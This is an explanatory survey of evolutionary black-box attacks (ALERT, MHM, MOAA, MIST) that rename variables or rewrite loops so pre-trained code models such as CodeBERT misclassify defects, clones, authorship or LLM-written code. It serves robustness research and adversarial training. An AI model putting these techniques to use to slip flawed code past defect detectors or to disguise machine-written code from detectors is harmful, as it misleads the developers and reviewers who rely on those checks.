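# Evolutionary Search for Adversarial Code Examples: Genetic Algorithms and NSGA-II against Pre-trained Code Models

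## Code models, adversarial programs and evolutionary search

A pre-trained code model is a neural network trained on a large body of source code and then fine-tuned, or trained further, for one task, such as judging whether a function contains a defect. Its output depends on the names programmers choose as well as on what the code does, so renaming a variable can change the model's answer even though the program runs exactly as before. A rewritten program that has this effect is an adversarial example, and the model under attack is the victim model.

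Finding adversarial examples by hand is slow because a function may contain a dozen names, each with many possible replacements. Evolutionary algorithms automate the search by keeping a set of candidate rewrites, varying and combining them, and retaining those that come closest to making the target model give a wrong answer. Some optimize only for a wrong answer. Others, mostly built on an algorithm called NSGA-II, also optimize for natural names and few edits. They compare candidates by Pareto dominance, where one candidate beats another if it is no worse on any objective and better on at least one.

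### The victim models

In *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models*, Asgari, de Koning and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 studies that rewrite programs without changing their behaviour and check whether a model's output stays stable. CodeBERT (15 studies), GraphCodeBERT (12) and CodeT5 (6) were recurring targets.

CodeBERT is the oldest of these models. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2020) built it on the architecture of RoBERTa-base, a language model for ordinary text, with 125 million parameters. They trained it on 2.1 million functions paired with documentation and 6.4 million functions without any, in Python, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Ruby and Go. In one training task, the model predicts a hidden 15% of the tokens from the rest. In the other, small auxiliary models put plausible tokens into some positions, and CodeBERT learns to distinguish the original tokens from the replacements. An attacker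 can also use a model trained on the first task to generate new names, since it can predict a hidden name from the surrounding code.

Guo, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *GraphCodeBERT*, added data flow, a graph whose nodes are variables and whose edges record where each value comes from. For the statement `v = max_value - min_value`, edges run from `max_value` and `min_value` to `v`. They added it because programmers often choose uninformative names, so a model needs another way to work out what `v` holds. They kept the hidden-token task and added two more, predicting missing edges of the graph and matching each node to where the variable appears in the code. Renaming attacks still fool GraphCodeBERT. Renaming leaves the edges unchanged, but the names still reach the model, both in the code and in the list of variables that follows it in the input.

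CodeT5 can generate text and code as well as classify code. Its encoder takes in code, and its decoder produces text or code; *CodeT5-RNN* (2026), which builds on the encoder, reports 12 layers in each. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *CodeT5*, trained the model to recognise which tokens are identifiers (names chosen by the programmer) and to recover them when masked. One training task hides every identifier in a program at once, an idea that *A Syntax-Guided Multi-Task Learning Approach for Turducken-Style Code Generation* (2023) traces to code obfuscation. CodeT5's training data covered CodeBERT's six languages plus C and C#.

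All three are small and fairly old by current standards. Asgari and colleagues found encoder-only models such as CodeBERT in 62.2% of the studies they reviewed, and purely generative models such as the GPT family in 26.7%. Most of what researchers know about these attacks therefore concerns models from 2020 and 2021.

Programmers can invent any name, so no fixed vocabulary can contain them all. The models therefore use byte-pair encoding, which splits an unfamiliar word into shorter sub-tokens that are in the vocabulary. For example, `index2dict` becomes `index`, `2` and `dict`. Renaming a variable can thus change several input positions everywhere the variable occurs, and a very long name can disturb the output simply because it splits into many sub-tokens.

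### The tasks

Fine-tuning turns one pre-trained model into many victims. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search*, got 18 out of the three models above. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization for Contextual Adversarial Example Generation*, ran their NSGA-II attack, MOAA, on five tasks:

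| Task | Input and answer | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | One function; defective or clean | 27,318 C functions from the open-source projects FFmpeg and QEMU |
| Clone detection | Two pieces of code; whether they do the same thing | BigCloneBench, with over 6 million true and 260,000 false pairs of Java methods |
| Authorship attribution | One program; who wrote it | Python solutions to 10 Google Code Jam problems by 70 authors |
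| Translation | A function; the same function in another language | 11,800 matching pairs in Java and C# |
| Summarization | A function; a comment in plain language | CodeSearchNet, with documented functions in six languages |

The victim models' accuracy before an attack varies widely by task. In *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT on the first three tasks before attacking them with ALERT, their own method. Both models reached about 97% accuracy on clone detection and about 90% on authorship, but only 64% on defect detection. The defect data are in C, which was not in either model's pre-training data. A model that misclassifies more than a third of the functions is probably unsure about many of the others, and smaller changes are enough to flip an unsure model's predictions. A high success rate against a defect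 detector may therefore be due as much to the detector's uncertainty as to the strength of the attack. The authorship success rates are imprecise because the test set holds only 132 programs, so a single program shifts the rate by nearly a percentage point.

### Unchanged behaviour, changed answer

Let M be the victim, x a program that M classifies correctly, and x′ a rewritten version. Then x′ is an adversarial example if it meets two conditions:

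1. x′ behaves as x does on every input.
2. M(x′) ≠ M(x).

Meeting the second condition counts as an error because the first keeps the program's behaviour unchanged. A defect is still a defect and two clones are still clones, so the correct answer stays the same. The argument is weaker for authorship, because names are part of a programmer's style and renaming them removes real evidence about who wrote the code. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (Yefet, Alon and Yahav, 2019) used much the same definition but also required the change to be small. Its attack was targeted, meaning that it forces one particular wrong answer, whereas ALERT is untargeted and accepts any wrong answer.

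Yang and colleagues give an example from the defect data, a function that tests whether a buffer is empty:

```c
static int buffer_empty(Buffer *buffer)
{
    return buffer->offset == 0;
}
```

A victim model fine-tuned from CodeBERT classifies this function correctly, but its prediction flips when ALERT renames the parameter `buffer` to `queue`. It also flips when MHM, an older attack that draws names at random from a fixed collection, renames the parameter to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. Both rewrites meet the two conditions, and a C compiler treats all three versions alike. A person reading the code would find `queue` more natural, because a queue could plausibly be empty, while `qmp_async_cmd_handler` belongs to an unrelated part of the program.

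Definitions of adversarial examples from image recognition often require that people cannot notice the change, and Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Security of Language Models for Code*, describe the changes as typically imperceptible. Renaming can't literally meet that standard, since anyone who compares the two versions will see the new name. Researchers instead ask for naturalness, meaning that the new name looks like something a programmer would have written there. Naturalness is not part of the two conditions above, and only some attacks are designed to achieve it as well.

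### What the attacker can see

In each query, the attacker usually sends a program to the victim model and gets back a label and a confidence, for example "defective, 0.83". This is a black-box attack because the attacker sees neither the weights nor the gradients. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data*, call it score-based, as opposed to decision-based attacks, where only the label comes back. A search that ranks candidates by confidence needs the score, because with labels alone all unsuccessful candidates rank equally.

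Attackers have reason to limit their queries because companies usually run their models on remote servers. The companies may charge for calls or limit them, and a long run of near-identical programs may look suspicious. ALERT avoids some queries by proposing names with its own copy of CodeBERT or GraphCodeBERT, which anyone can download. This also means that the attacker knows, or has guessed, which public model the victim came from, which is somewhat more than the term "black-box" implies.

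The published searches come largely from university groups and industrial laboratories (Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab for Zhang and colleagues), which use the word "attacker" by convention. The searches are meant to measure robustness. Software testers call the same procedure metamorphic testing. The tester checks only that two equivalent programs get the same answer, so nobody has to establish the correct output for each new program. All 45 studies in the review by Asgari and colleagues used metamorphic testing to test robustness. The practical worry is that a detector in a company's build process could pass a vulnerable function because its author prefers other variable names, or because someone chose the names to hide the flaw. Developers can also add the adversarial examples, correctly labelled, to the training data and fine-tune the model again.

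### Evolution with two names

Take a program in which two variables, a and b, may receive new names. In ALERT's notation ⟨a:x, b:y⟩ stands for the rewrite that renames a to x and b to y, while ⟨a:x, b:b⟩ leaves b as it was. Each such list is a chromosome, each pair in it is a gene, and the chromosomes that the search holds at any time are its population. Fitness is the number by which the search ranks them. In ALERT it is the fall in the victim's confidence in the correct label y:

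fitness(x′) = M(x)[y] − M(x′)[y]

As an example with invented figures, suppose the victim model correctly classifies the original program with confidence 0.90, and the population starts with two chromosomes. The first, ⟨a:x, b:b⟩, lowers the confidence to 0.70, so its fitness is 0.20. The second, ⟨a:a, b:y⟩, lowers it to 0.75, so its fitness is 0.15.

Crossover cuts two parents at the same position and joins the front of one to the back of the other. A cut after the first gene combines a:x from the first parent with b:y from the second to give ⟨a:x, b:y⟩. The victim model's confidence for this child is 0.55, so the child's fitness is 0.35. Mutation replaces the substitute in a randomly chosen gene with another. For example, it could turn ⟨a:x, b:b⟩ into ⟨a:z, b:b⟩, which has a confidence of 0.80 and a fitness of 0.10. Selection then pools parents and children and keeps the fittest two, here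 ⟨a:x, b:y⟩ and ⟨a:x, b:b⟩.

In the next generation, mutation might turn ⟨a:x, b:y⟩ into ⟨a:w, b:y⟩ and lower the victim's confidence in the correct label to 0.45. Because there are only two labels, the victim now predicts the wrong one. The search has found an adversarial example after six queries: one for the original, two for the starting population and three for the children.

If a program has only two variables, a search can try every combination of names. If each variable has 30 substitutes and may also keep its own name, there are 31 × 31 = 961 combinations. With ten variables, there are about 800 trillion. The search also cannot safely treat the variables one at a time, because two renames that have little effect separately may together change the model's answer. Yang and colleagues therefore describe the problem as combinatorial, and use a genetic algorithm when a quicker method,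 which changes one variable after another, gets stuck.

Evolutionary search also suits code because it does not need a gradient. An attack on an image classifier can follow the gradient to a wrong answer, shifting each pixel by an amount too small to notice. Code cannot be changed this gradually, because there is no name halfway between `buffer` and `queue`, and most small changes to a program's text stop it from compiling. A genetic algorithm needs only a supply of legal candidates and a score for each. Crossover and mutation handle whole names, so if every substitute is legal, the children are usually legal too, provided that two variables do not end up with the same name. Zhou and colleagues point out that the requirements on an edit (valid syntax, the same meaning, few changes) can conflict with the aim of fooling the model, so they argue for searching on several objectives together.

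A failed search does not prove that the victim is robust on that program, because the search may have stopped too early or its list may not have included a name that would fool the victim. Success rates are therefore lower bounds on how often a victim can be fooled.

### Counting successes and queries

Attack success rate is, roughly, the share of attacked programs for which the search finds an adversarial example. Yang and colleagues make this exact. Their set X contains only programs that the victim classifies correctly and that have at least one local variable, and the rate is

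ASR = |{x ∈ X : M(x′) ≠ M(x)}| / |X|

Zhou and colleagues instead divide by the total number of examples the algorithm generated. The two definitions may nearly coincide for a method that returns one result per program, but MOAA returns a set. If it generates ten examples for each of two programs, and all ten succeed on the first but only one on the second, the success rate is 100% counted by program and 55% counted by example.

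Published success rates for the same attack can differ widely. For ALERT against GraphCodeBERT on authorship attribution, Yang and colleagues report 61.47%, while Zhou and colleagues report 34.04%. Different denominators may explain part of the gap, and differences in fine-tuning or test programs could explain the rest. Comparing results within one paper is therefore much safer than comparing them across papers.

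Translation and summarization need a different definition of a successful attack because they have no label to change. Zhou and colleagues score the output with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences it shares with a reference text, or with CodeBLEU, which also compares the structure and data flow of code. They count an attack as successful when the score drops below half its original value. Such a drop shows that the output moved far from the reference, which is a less definite result than a wrong label.

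Papers also count queries differently. Yang and colleagues count the calls an attack makes across the data set. Zhou and colleagues average over successful attacks and stop counting at the first adversarial example, so their figure excludes queries spent on programs that never yield one. By their count, ALERT needed about 2,290 queries per success against CodeBERT on authorship attribution, and MOAA needed about 110 against CodeT5 on defect detection.

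## Setting the search space: which edits are allowed

An evolutionary search can only find rewrites that its rules allow. The rules need to be loose enough to include rewrites that fool the victim model, but strict enough to keep broken programs from filling the search. Because nobody can run a program on every possible input to confirm that its behaviour is unchanged, attacks rely on kinds of edit that should preserve behaviour by construction, such as renaming a variable consistently.

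*Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models* (Zhang, Li et al., 2020) introduced MHM and compared it with GeneticAttack, a genetic algorithm made for ordinary text. GeneticAttack replaces words with similar ones and uses a language model to filter out unlikely results. Both attacks targeted a neural network that sorts C and C++ programs by the problem they solve. GeneticAttack changed the network's answer for 92.5% of the programs, but only 11.1% of its rewrites were valid, so its success rate counting only valid rewrites was 10.3%. MHM changed the answer for 71.3%, and all of its rewrites were valid.

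### Safe renaming

In the C function below, `limit` is a global variable from elsewhere in the file, and `struct item` has two fields, `size` and `capacity`.

```c
int clip(struct item *it, int size)
{
    int extra = size - limit;
    if (extra > 0)
        it->size = limit;
    return extra;
}
```

Renaming `extra` to `excess` in all three places is safe. It meets these rules:

- The function itself defines the variable.
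- Every occurrence changes together.
- The new name is legal and is not a keyword of the language.
- The new name does not already occur in the code.
- The edit leaves the fields of structures alone.

ALERT follows all of them. It renames only local variables that the snippet defines and initialises, and it skips any variable that shares its name with a field, so it would not rename `size` here. MHM also renames functions, which is safe only if the snippet contains every call to them. MHM checks that each new name starts with a letter or underscore and contains only letters, digits and underscores. The keyword `while` passes this check, so an attack also needs a list of keywords to exclude.

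Breaking a rule can have quite different effects:

| Edit to `clip` | What goes wrong | What detects it |
|---|---|---|
| `extra` → `while` | A keyword cannot be a variable name | Parser |
| `extra` → `excess`, in the declaration only | Later lines use a name that no longer exists | Compiler |
| `extra` → `size` | The function declares `size` twice | Compiler |
| `limit` → `cap` | The file defines `limit` but no `cap` | Compiler |
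| `extra` → `limit` | The new local variable hides the global one, and the function computes with an uninitialised value | Running a test |
| `size` → `capacity`, field included | The function overwrites the wrong field | Running a test that inspects the item |

A parser checks only the grammar. A compiler also checks that names exist and types match, but not that the function computes the right result. Tests come closest to checking behaviour, but only on the inputs they include.

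Python offers less protection than C because it looks up names only while the program runs. Take these lines from the body of a Python function:

```python
total = 0
for p in prices:
    total = total + p
return total
```

If a faulty tool renames only the left-hand `total` on the third line to `acc`, Python reports no error, and the function returns 0 for every list of prices.

Many functions in the defect data use types and functions defined elsewhere in FFmpeg or QEMU, so they do not compile on their own, and researchers often have to check edits with only a parser. A parser can miss edits that break the program. *Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization for Contextual Adversarial Example Generation* gives an example in which two rival attacks edit a function that adds an element to a queue. MHM renames `size` to `name`, and Greedy Attack, the first stage of ALERT, renames it to `address`.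 But `size` occurs in that function only as a field, in `queue->size`, so the edited code won't compile unless the structure happens to have a field with the new name. Neither edit fooled the victim model, but if one had, a check of the model's predicted label alone would have counted a broken program as an adversarial example.

### Where the new names come from

MHM draws its names from a fixed vocabulary with equal probability, so `count` is no more likely to become `cnt` than any other name on the list. Mercuri, Saletta and Ferretti (2023), in *Evolutionary Approaches for Adversarial Attacks on Neural Source Code Classifiers*, used a list of about 450,000 English words, which can turn `x` and `y` into `home` and `water`. A fixed list takes little compute and needs no second model, but the names are chosen without regard to the surrounding code. Some English words, such as `for`, `while`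 and `return`, are also programming keywords. Their pseudocode checks only that the new word is not already in use, so anyone implementing it would need to filter out keywords too.

ALERT instead gets its names from a pre-trained model. For `index2dict`, which the tokenizer splits into `index`, `2` and `dict`, it works as follows:

1. CodeBERT or GraphCodeBERT predicts likely replacements for each of the three sub-tokens from the surrounding code.
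2. ALERT puts the replacements together into candidate names.
3. The model computes an embedding, a vector that represents a token in its context, for each new sub-token. ALERT joins these into one vector v and compares it with the corresponding vector u for the original name.
4. ALERT ranks the candidates by cosine similarity, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way.

Yang and colleagues rank the candidate names because a name can fit its surroundings and still mean something quite different from the original. They generate 60 candidates for each occurrence of a variable and keep the best 30. They then pool the lists from all occurrences and remove duplicates, keywords and illegal names. A variable that appears in several places can therefore end up with more than 30 substitutes.

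MOAA uses CodeT5 to predict the whole name at once. *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure for MIST, a later NSGA-II attack that borrows it from MOAA. MIST masks every occurrence of the chosen variable, and CodeT5 proposes 40 replacement names. MIST then picks from these at random until it finds a name that is legal and not already in the code. The check for duplicates probably matters more here than with a random word list, because a name that suits the context may well be one that the function already uses.

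ALERT replaces a name piece by piece and prefers results close to the original, whereas MOAA generates names with CodeT5, whose input no longer contains the old name. In one function from the defect data, `set_system_memory_map`, the parameter `mr` became `fr` under ALERT and `memory_map` under MOAA. All the attacks that Zhou and colleagues compared fooled the victim model on this function, but only MOAA's name is meaningful to a reader, and its words already appeared in the function's name.

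Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the source of substitute names affects the attack itself. They replaced CodeT5's names in MOAA with ALERT's and left the rest of MOAA unchanged. The original version had higher success rates and needed fewer queries against all three victim models on defect detection, clone detection and authorship attribution. This is fairly good evidence that better candidates help the search as well as the reader.

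### Structural rewrites

Renaming variables is the most common edit in the literature. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, collected 94 different transformations from 28 publications. Variable renaming appears in 25 of the 28, and converting `for` loops to `while` loops appears in nine.

MIST adds structural rewrites because people who disguise code tend to change its logic as well as its names. It attacks a detector that classifies functions as written by a person or by a language model. In one Java example, the detector correctly labeled a function as written by a language model, with 99.99% confidence. Replacing the function's `for` loop with an equivalent `while` loop changed the label to human-written, with 99.90% confidence.

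MIST has five rewrites, and each also works in reverse. The examples in the table come from Yin and colleagues, and the exceptions follow from the rules of Java and Python.

| Rewrite | Example | When it can change behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Loops | `for` ↔ `while` | The loop contains `continue` |
| Branches | `if`–`else` ↔ two separate `if`s | The first branch changes a variable that the second condition tests |
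| Increments and decrements | `j--` ↔ `j = j - 1` | The edit is inside a larger expression: `a[j--]` uses the old value of `j`, `a[j = j - 1]` the new one |
| Compound assignment | `x += y` ↔ `x = x + y` | `x` is a Python list: `+=` alters the list itself, so any other variable that refers to it changes too |
| Constants | `print("Hello, World!")` ↔ `message = "Hello, World!"` and `print(message)` | The new variable takes a name already in use |

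MIST guards against the last of these by checking the temporary variable's name. The loop problem is easy to miss:

```java
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
    if (a[i] < 0) continue;
    sum += a[i];
}
```

A simple conversion to `while` moves `i++` to the end of the loop body. At the first negative number, `continue` then skips the increment and the loop never ends. The rewritten program still compiles and passes every test without negative numbers.

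Yin and colleagues treat all their edits as safe by design, so their search has no separate objective or constraint for correct behaviour. Tests of other tools show that a paper's claim that its rewrites are equivalent needs some checking. Hort and colleagues took 39 published transformations from four code repositories, applied them to C functions and inspected up to 20 results for each. Although the developers had presented all 39 as behaviour-preserving, 23 changed what the code did. The remaining 16 may contain errors that a larger sample would expose. MIST was not among the tools tested, and it works on Java and Python, so these results are weak evidence about its own error rate.

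Structural rewrites also apply only to functions that contain the code they change, such as a loop, while nearly any function has a variable. Of the 16 transformations that passed the inspection, only four applied to every function in the test set, and those altered whitespace, comments or dead code. Some of the others applied to just three of the 2,732 functions.

### The table of style frequencies

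MIST does not apply its structural rewrites uniformly at random. Yin and colleagues first count how often each form occurs in the detector's training data, separately for Java and Python and for human and machine authors. If a rewrite turns form b into form a, and the two forms occur N_b and N_a times in a given group, then

P(b → a) = N_a / (N_b + N_a)

When a language model wrote the target Java function, MIST uses the frequencies from human Java code. Suppose, for illustration, that human programmers wrote 700 `for` loops and 300 `while` loops. MIST then converts each `for` loop in the target to a `while` loop with probability 300/1,000 = 0.3. The table also gives the probability of converting a `while` loop to a `for` loop, 0.7, which leaves a 0.3 chance that the `while` loop stays unchanged. Applying both probabilities gives every loop a 0.3 chance of ending up as a `while` loop, so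 the rewritten function has, on average, the same mix of loops as human code.

This pushes the candidate towards the wrong answer before the search makes any queries about it. It suits attacks on authorship detectors, which rely partly on style. The advantage would probably be smaller for defect detection, as there is less reason to expect defective and clean functions to differ in their choice of loops. The method also requires labelled examples of both classes, which an outside attacker may not have.

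### Dead code

Twelve of the 28 publications that Hort and colleagues collected add dead code, which has no effect on the result. Yefet and colleagues declare an unused variable, give it a random name and then search for a better one, as they would for an existing variable. Mercuri and colleagues insert a block before the function's closing bracket, under a condition that is never true, such as `while (1==2)`. These edits work on any function, even one with no variable to rename, and leave existing names unchanged.

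Yin and colleagues leave dead code out of MIST to keep the results natural. A programmer might well prefer one kind of loop to another, but has little reason to write a block that can never run. Inserting dead code also changes a program much more than renaming does. In *Cost-Effective Adversarial Attacks Against Code LLM With Model Attention*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) generated 300 successful adversarial examples from the same set of programs, using renaming and dead-code insertion. The average edit distance from the original was 0.0458 for renaming and 0.3807 for dead code, so they restricted their study to renaming.

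### Edits as genes

A genetic algorithm has to cut, join and alter candidates, so each one needs a suitable representation. For renaming, ALERT uses a list of pairs, with one gene for each variable. Mercuri and colleagues use a tuple (an ordered list) of names, in which each entry's position shows which original name it replaces. The function's own name comes first, so (`function`, `x`, `y`, `z`) might become (`dog`, `home`, `water`, `z`). The program then substitutes the new names into the original source code. Inserted blocks of dead code become extra genes at the end of the tuple and don't change after that. Their algorithm uses only mutation, so it never has to combine two tuples of different lengths.

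In MIST, each mutation either renames a variable or applies structural rewrites, with equal probability. Crossover affects only the renamings.

MIST probably leaves structural edits out of crossover because of how candidates are encoded. In a list of renamings, the third gene refers to the same variable in every candidate, so swapping it between parents always makes sense. Structural edits have no such fixed positions. Moving a constant into a variable adds a name that the other parent doesn't have, and converting a loop changes which rewrites apply to it next. Combining half of one program's structure with half of another's could leave a variable without its declaration, or a loop without its increment. Under MIST's rule, a useful structural edit spreads only if the candidates that carry it survive.

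Even with renamings, two legal parents can produce an illegal child. Crossing ⟨a:x, b:b⟩ with ⟨a:a, b:x⟩ after the first gene gives ⟨a:x, b:x⟩, in which two variables share a name. Suppose the original Python code sets a = 1 and b = 2 and returns a − b, which is −1. The child sets x = 1, then x = 2, and returns x − x, which is 0. A search therefore has to check for collisions after every crossover and repair or discard any child that has one.

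### The size of the space

Suppose a function has six variables and each has 40 possible substitutes. A variable may also keep its own name, which makes 41 options for each, and the number of combinations is

41⁶ = 4,750,104,241

or about 4.75 billion, including the original program. At 100 queries a second, trying them all would take roughly a year and a half.

Removing collisions does not help much. If the six lists have no names in common, no two variables can collide and the total stays the same. If all six variables share the same 40 candidates, the number of combinations without a collision is

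Σ C(6, j) × 40! / (40 − j)!, for j from 0 to 6

where j is the number of variables that change and C(6, j) is the number of ways to choose them. The sum is 3,271,509,001, which is 31% fewer.

The length of the word list matters far more. With 450,000 English words to choose from for each variable, the same function has about 8 × 10³³ combinations. Mercuri and colleagues found that the words in their successful attacks varied widely between runs, and they suggest that the search had not explored the whole list. Structural rewrites also enlarge the space. If the function also has five places where the code can take either of two forms, the number of combinations rises from 4.75 billion to 152 billion.

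Sun and colleagues identify the size of this space and the cost of queries as the two main obstacles to black-box attacks. Attacks can shrink the space by allowing fewer kinds of edit or by searching greedily, but they may then miss stronger examples. Limiting the number of edits also shrinks it. In the six-variable function, 86% of the combinations rename every variable and only 24,241 rename two or fewer, so a search that favors small edits concentrates on a tiny part of the space.

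## Setting the objectives: fooling the model, natural names, small edits

ALERT guides its search with a single number, the victim model's confidence in the correct label. The NSGA-II attacks add scores for how natural the names are and how small the edits are. Zhou and colleagues call such criteria subjective, but each one needs a formula because the search has to compare thousands of candidates without human judges.

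### Three scores

MOAA and MIST each compute three scores for a candidate x′, and both minimise all three.

| Aim | MOAA | MIST |
|---|---|---|
| Fool the victim | Adversarial loss: M(x′)[y] | Adversarial loss: f₁ = M(x′)[y] |
| Keep names natural | "Semantic similarity": apparently the same sum as in MIST | Semantic distance: f₂ = Σ (1 − cos(vᵢ, vᵢ′)) over the names in x |
| Keep edits small | Modification rate: changed tokens ÷ all tokens | Edit distance: f₃ = single-character edits that turn x into x′ |

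The adversarial loss is the victim model's confidence in the correct label y. ALERT's fitness function measures the drop in this confidence, so both rank candidates in the same order. With two labels, a loss below 0.5 means the attack has succeeded, but with 70 authors it may not. If the victim assigns 0.30 to the correct author and at most 0.02 to any other, its prediction is still correct. If it assigns 0.45 to the correct author and 0.50 to another author, its prediction is wrong, even though the loss is higher.

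In the naturalness score, vᵢ is the vector for a name and vᵢ′ the vector for its replacement. A name that stays the same adds 0, and a new one adds anything from 0 to 2. MOAA calls its version "semantic similarity", which is misleading because MOAA minimises the score, and minimising a real similarity would favour the least fitting names. MOAA's averages, in the appendix to *Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization for Contextual Adversarial Example Generation*, run from 1.01 to 3.58, so they can't be plain cosines, which never exceed 1. They fit a sum of distances like the one Yin and colleagues give for MIST, where 0 means no name has changed.

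The score is a sum, so it mixes how odd the new names are with how many there are. Three mild changes at a distance of 0.3 each add up to 0.9, which is more than one strange name at 0.8. The sum covers only the names in the original program, so a structural rewrite, such as replacing a `for` loop with a `while` loop, affects MIST's edit distance but adds little or nothing to its naturalness score. The sum also measures how close each new name is to the old one, which is not quite the same as how natural it looks to a reader.

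The function `buffer_empty` shows how the two measures of edit size differ. It has 17 tokens, two of which are the parameter `buffer`. Renaming the parameter to `queue` or to `qmp_async_cmd_handler` gives the same modification rate, 2/17 or about 12%, but the edit distances are 8 and 38 characters. MIST's edit distance therefore penalises long names, while MOAA's modification rate counts only how many tokens changed. Dividing by the length of the program makes no difference to the search, because all the candidates it compares come from the same original, but it matters when researchers average over programs of different lengths.

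### When the victim writes text or code

For translation and summarization, MOAA relies on the output's BLEU or CodeBLEU score instead of a confidence. BLEU combines the precision of short word sequences:

BLEU = BP × exp((1/N) Σ log pₙ), for n from 1 to N

Here pₙ is the share of the output's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and BP is a penalty for outputs shorter than the reference. CodeBLEU is a weighted sum of four parts: BLEU, a BLEU variant that gives some tokens more weight, the syntax tree match, and the data flow match. The adversarial loss for these tasks appears to be the score itself, on a scale of 0 to 100. For translation, the average losses in the appendix are between about 27 and 43.

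In MOAA, an attack succeeds if the output's score falls below half its original value. A score of 40 has to drop below 20, but a score of 6 only has to drop below 3, so the attack needs to remove fewer points when the victim model's summaries were poor to begin with.

*Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) uses a stricter test for summarization, in which BLEU-4 (BLEU with N = 4) has to fall to 0. Even that can happen without any loss of meaning. Suppose the reference is "returns the number of active users", the victim originally reproduced it exactly, and after a rename it writes "returns the count of active users". Five of the six words match, but no run of four does. So p₄ is 0, and since BLEU is built on a geometric mean, the whole score is 0 too. (Some implementations smooth the counts to avoid this.)

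CodeBLEU has the opposite weakness. If a renamed variable makes the victim model translate `i < n` as `i <= n`, the translated program may read past the end of an array. But it shares nearly all its tokens and structure with the reference, so its CodeBLEU score stays high and the attack counts as a failure even though it caused a real bug.

### Weighted sums and Pareto dominance

The simplest way to handle three scores is to multiply each by a weight and add them up, which turns the problem back into a single-objective search. The candidates below are invented, but the figures are realistic for defect detection. The last two columns show the sums under different weights for loss, name distance and modification rate.

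| Candidate | Loss | Name distance | Modification rate | Weights 1, 0.1, 1 | Weights 1, 0.2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 1.6 | 0.16 | **0.42** | 0.58 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.48 | **0.52** |
| C | 0.30 | 1.2 | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

A wins with the first set of weights, but doubling the weight on name distance makes B the winner. Equal weights would not be neutral, because the scores have different ranges. In MOAA's plots for defect detection with CodeBERT, name distance reaches about 20, while the modification rate stays around 0.2 or less and the loss cannot exceed 1.

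No choice of weights gives C the best weighted sum. The point halfway between A and B has a loss of 0.25, a distance of 1.0 and a rate of 0.10, which is better than C on every score. The weighted sum at that point is the average of A's and B's sums, so at least one of A and B must have a better sum than C.

Pareto dominance compares the scores one by one. A has the lowest loss, and B has the smallest changes. C has a lower loss than B and beats A on both other scores. None of the three dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front, the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates. If C's loss were 0.45 instead of 0.30, B would be better on all three scores and would dominate C.

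With a weighted sum, the user must decide before the search how much confidence to trade for a more natural name. Dominance needs no weights, but it returns a set, so anyone who wants one example must still weigh the objectives afterwards. *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks On Text Classifiers Using Multi-Objective Genetic Optimization* (2020), an earlier attack based on NSGA-II, used an extra metric for this, which favoured candidates that were close to the original in structure and meaning and that a language model rated as fluent.

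### Why the unchanged program survives

Ordinary dominance also has an awkward consequence for attacks. The original program x fools nobody, yet no candidate can dominate it:

1. f₂(x) = f₃(x) = 0 and neither score can be negative, so a candidate that dominates x must also score 0 on both and have a lower f₁.
2. But f₃(x′) = 0 means that x′ is x, so its f₁ is the same.

The proof also works for MOAA, because a modification rate of 0 means that no token has changed. If x enters the population, dominance alone will never remove it. MIST starts from mutated copies of x, but a structural mutation can leave every loop and branch unchanged, in which case the copy is identical to x.

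Near-copies have much the same protection. A single small rename that lowers the confidence from 0.90 to 0.89 stays on the front until the search finds something at least as good on all three scores and better on one. Dominance treats fooling the victim as one of three aims, but it is the main purpose of an attack. The attack must therefore enforce success separately, through a constraint on which candidates may stay, a filter on the results, or a change to the dominance rule.

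None of MIST's three objectives requires the label to change, so it uses a filter instead. When Yin and colleagues collect examples for training, they take the first success for each function or, if there is none, the candidate that most lowered the detector's confidence in the correct label.

A filter is easy to add, but it does not change the search, and failed candidates can take up much of the population. MOAA's plotted candidates for clone detection with GraphCodeBERT suggest that this happens. The loss axis is marked from 0.6 to 1.0, and with two labels, the victim model is still right whenever its confidence in the correct label is above 0.5.

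Williams and Li (2023), in *Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation*, changed the dominance rule instead. (Li is also an author of the MOAA paper.) Their attack alters a few pixels of an image, and it compares two candidates as follows:

- A candidate that fools the classifier dominates one that does not.
- If both fool it, the one with the smaller change dominates.
- If neither does, the one with the lower loss dominates.

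They compared this rule with ordinary dominance on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Attacks that accept any wrong answer succeeded 85.4% of the time with the new rule and 84.3% with the ordinary one. Attacks that aim at one particular wrong answer succeeded 83.3% of the time with the new rule, but only 8.4% with the ordinary one.

That difference is huge, but it probably overstates the danger for code. Williams and Li kept only two candidates at a time, so one near-copy of the original could fill half the population. MIST keeps 30, and both MIST and MOAA accept any wrong answer.

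The new rule also no longer produces a set of trade-offs, because it ranks any two candidates whose relevant scores differ. A code attack could keep such a set by applying ordinary dominance to name distance and edit size only among candidates that already fool the victim model.

### HydraText

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization*, dealt with the same problem in HydraText, an attack that replaces words in ordinary text. They built the solution into the objectives. HydraText maximises its scores, so the signs are the reverse of those above:

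- f₁ is 1 if the label has changed, and otherwise 1 minus the victim's confidence in the correct label.
- f₂ is minus the number of words replaced.
- f₃ is the cosine similarity between vectors for the old and new texts.

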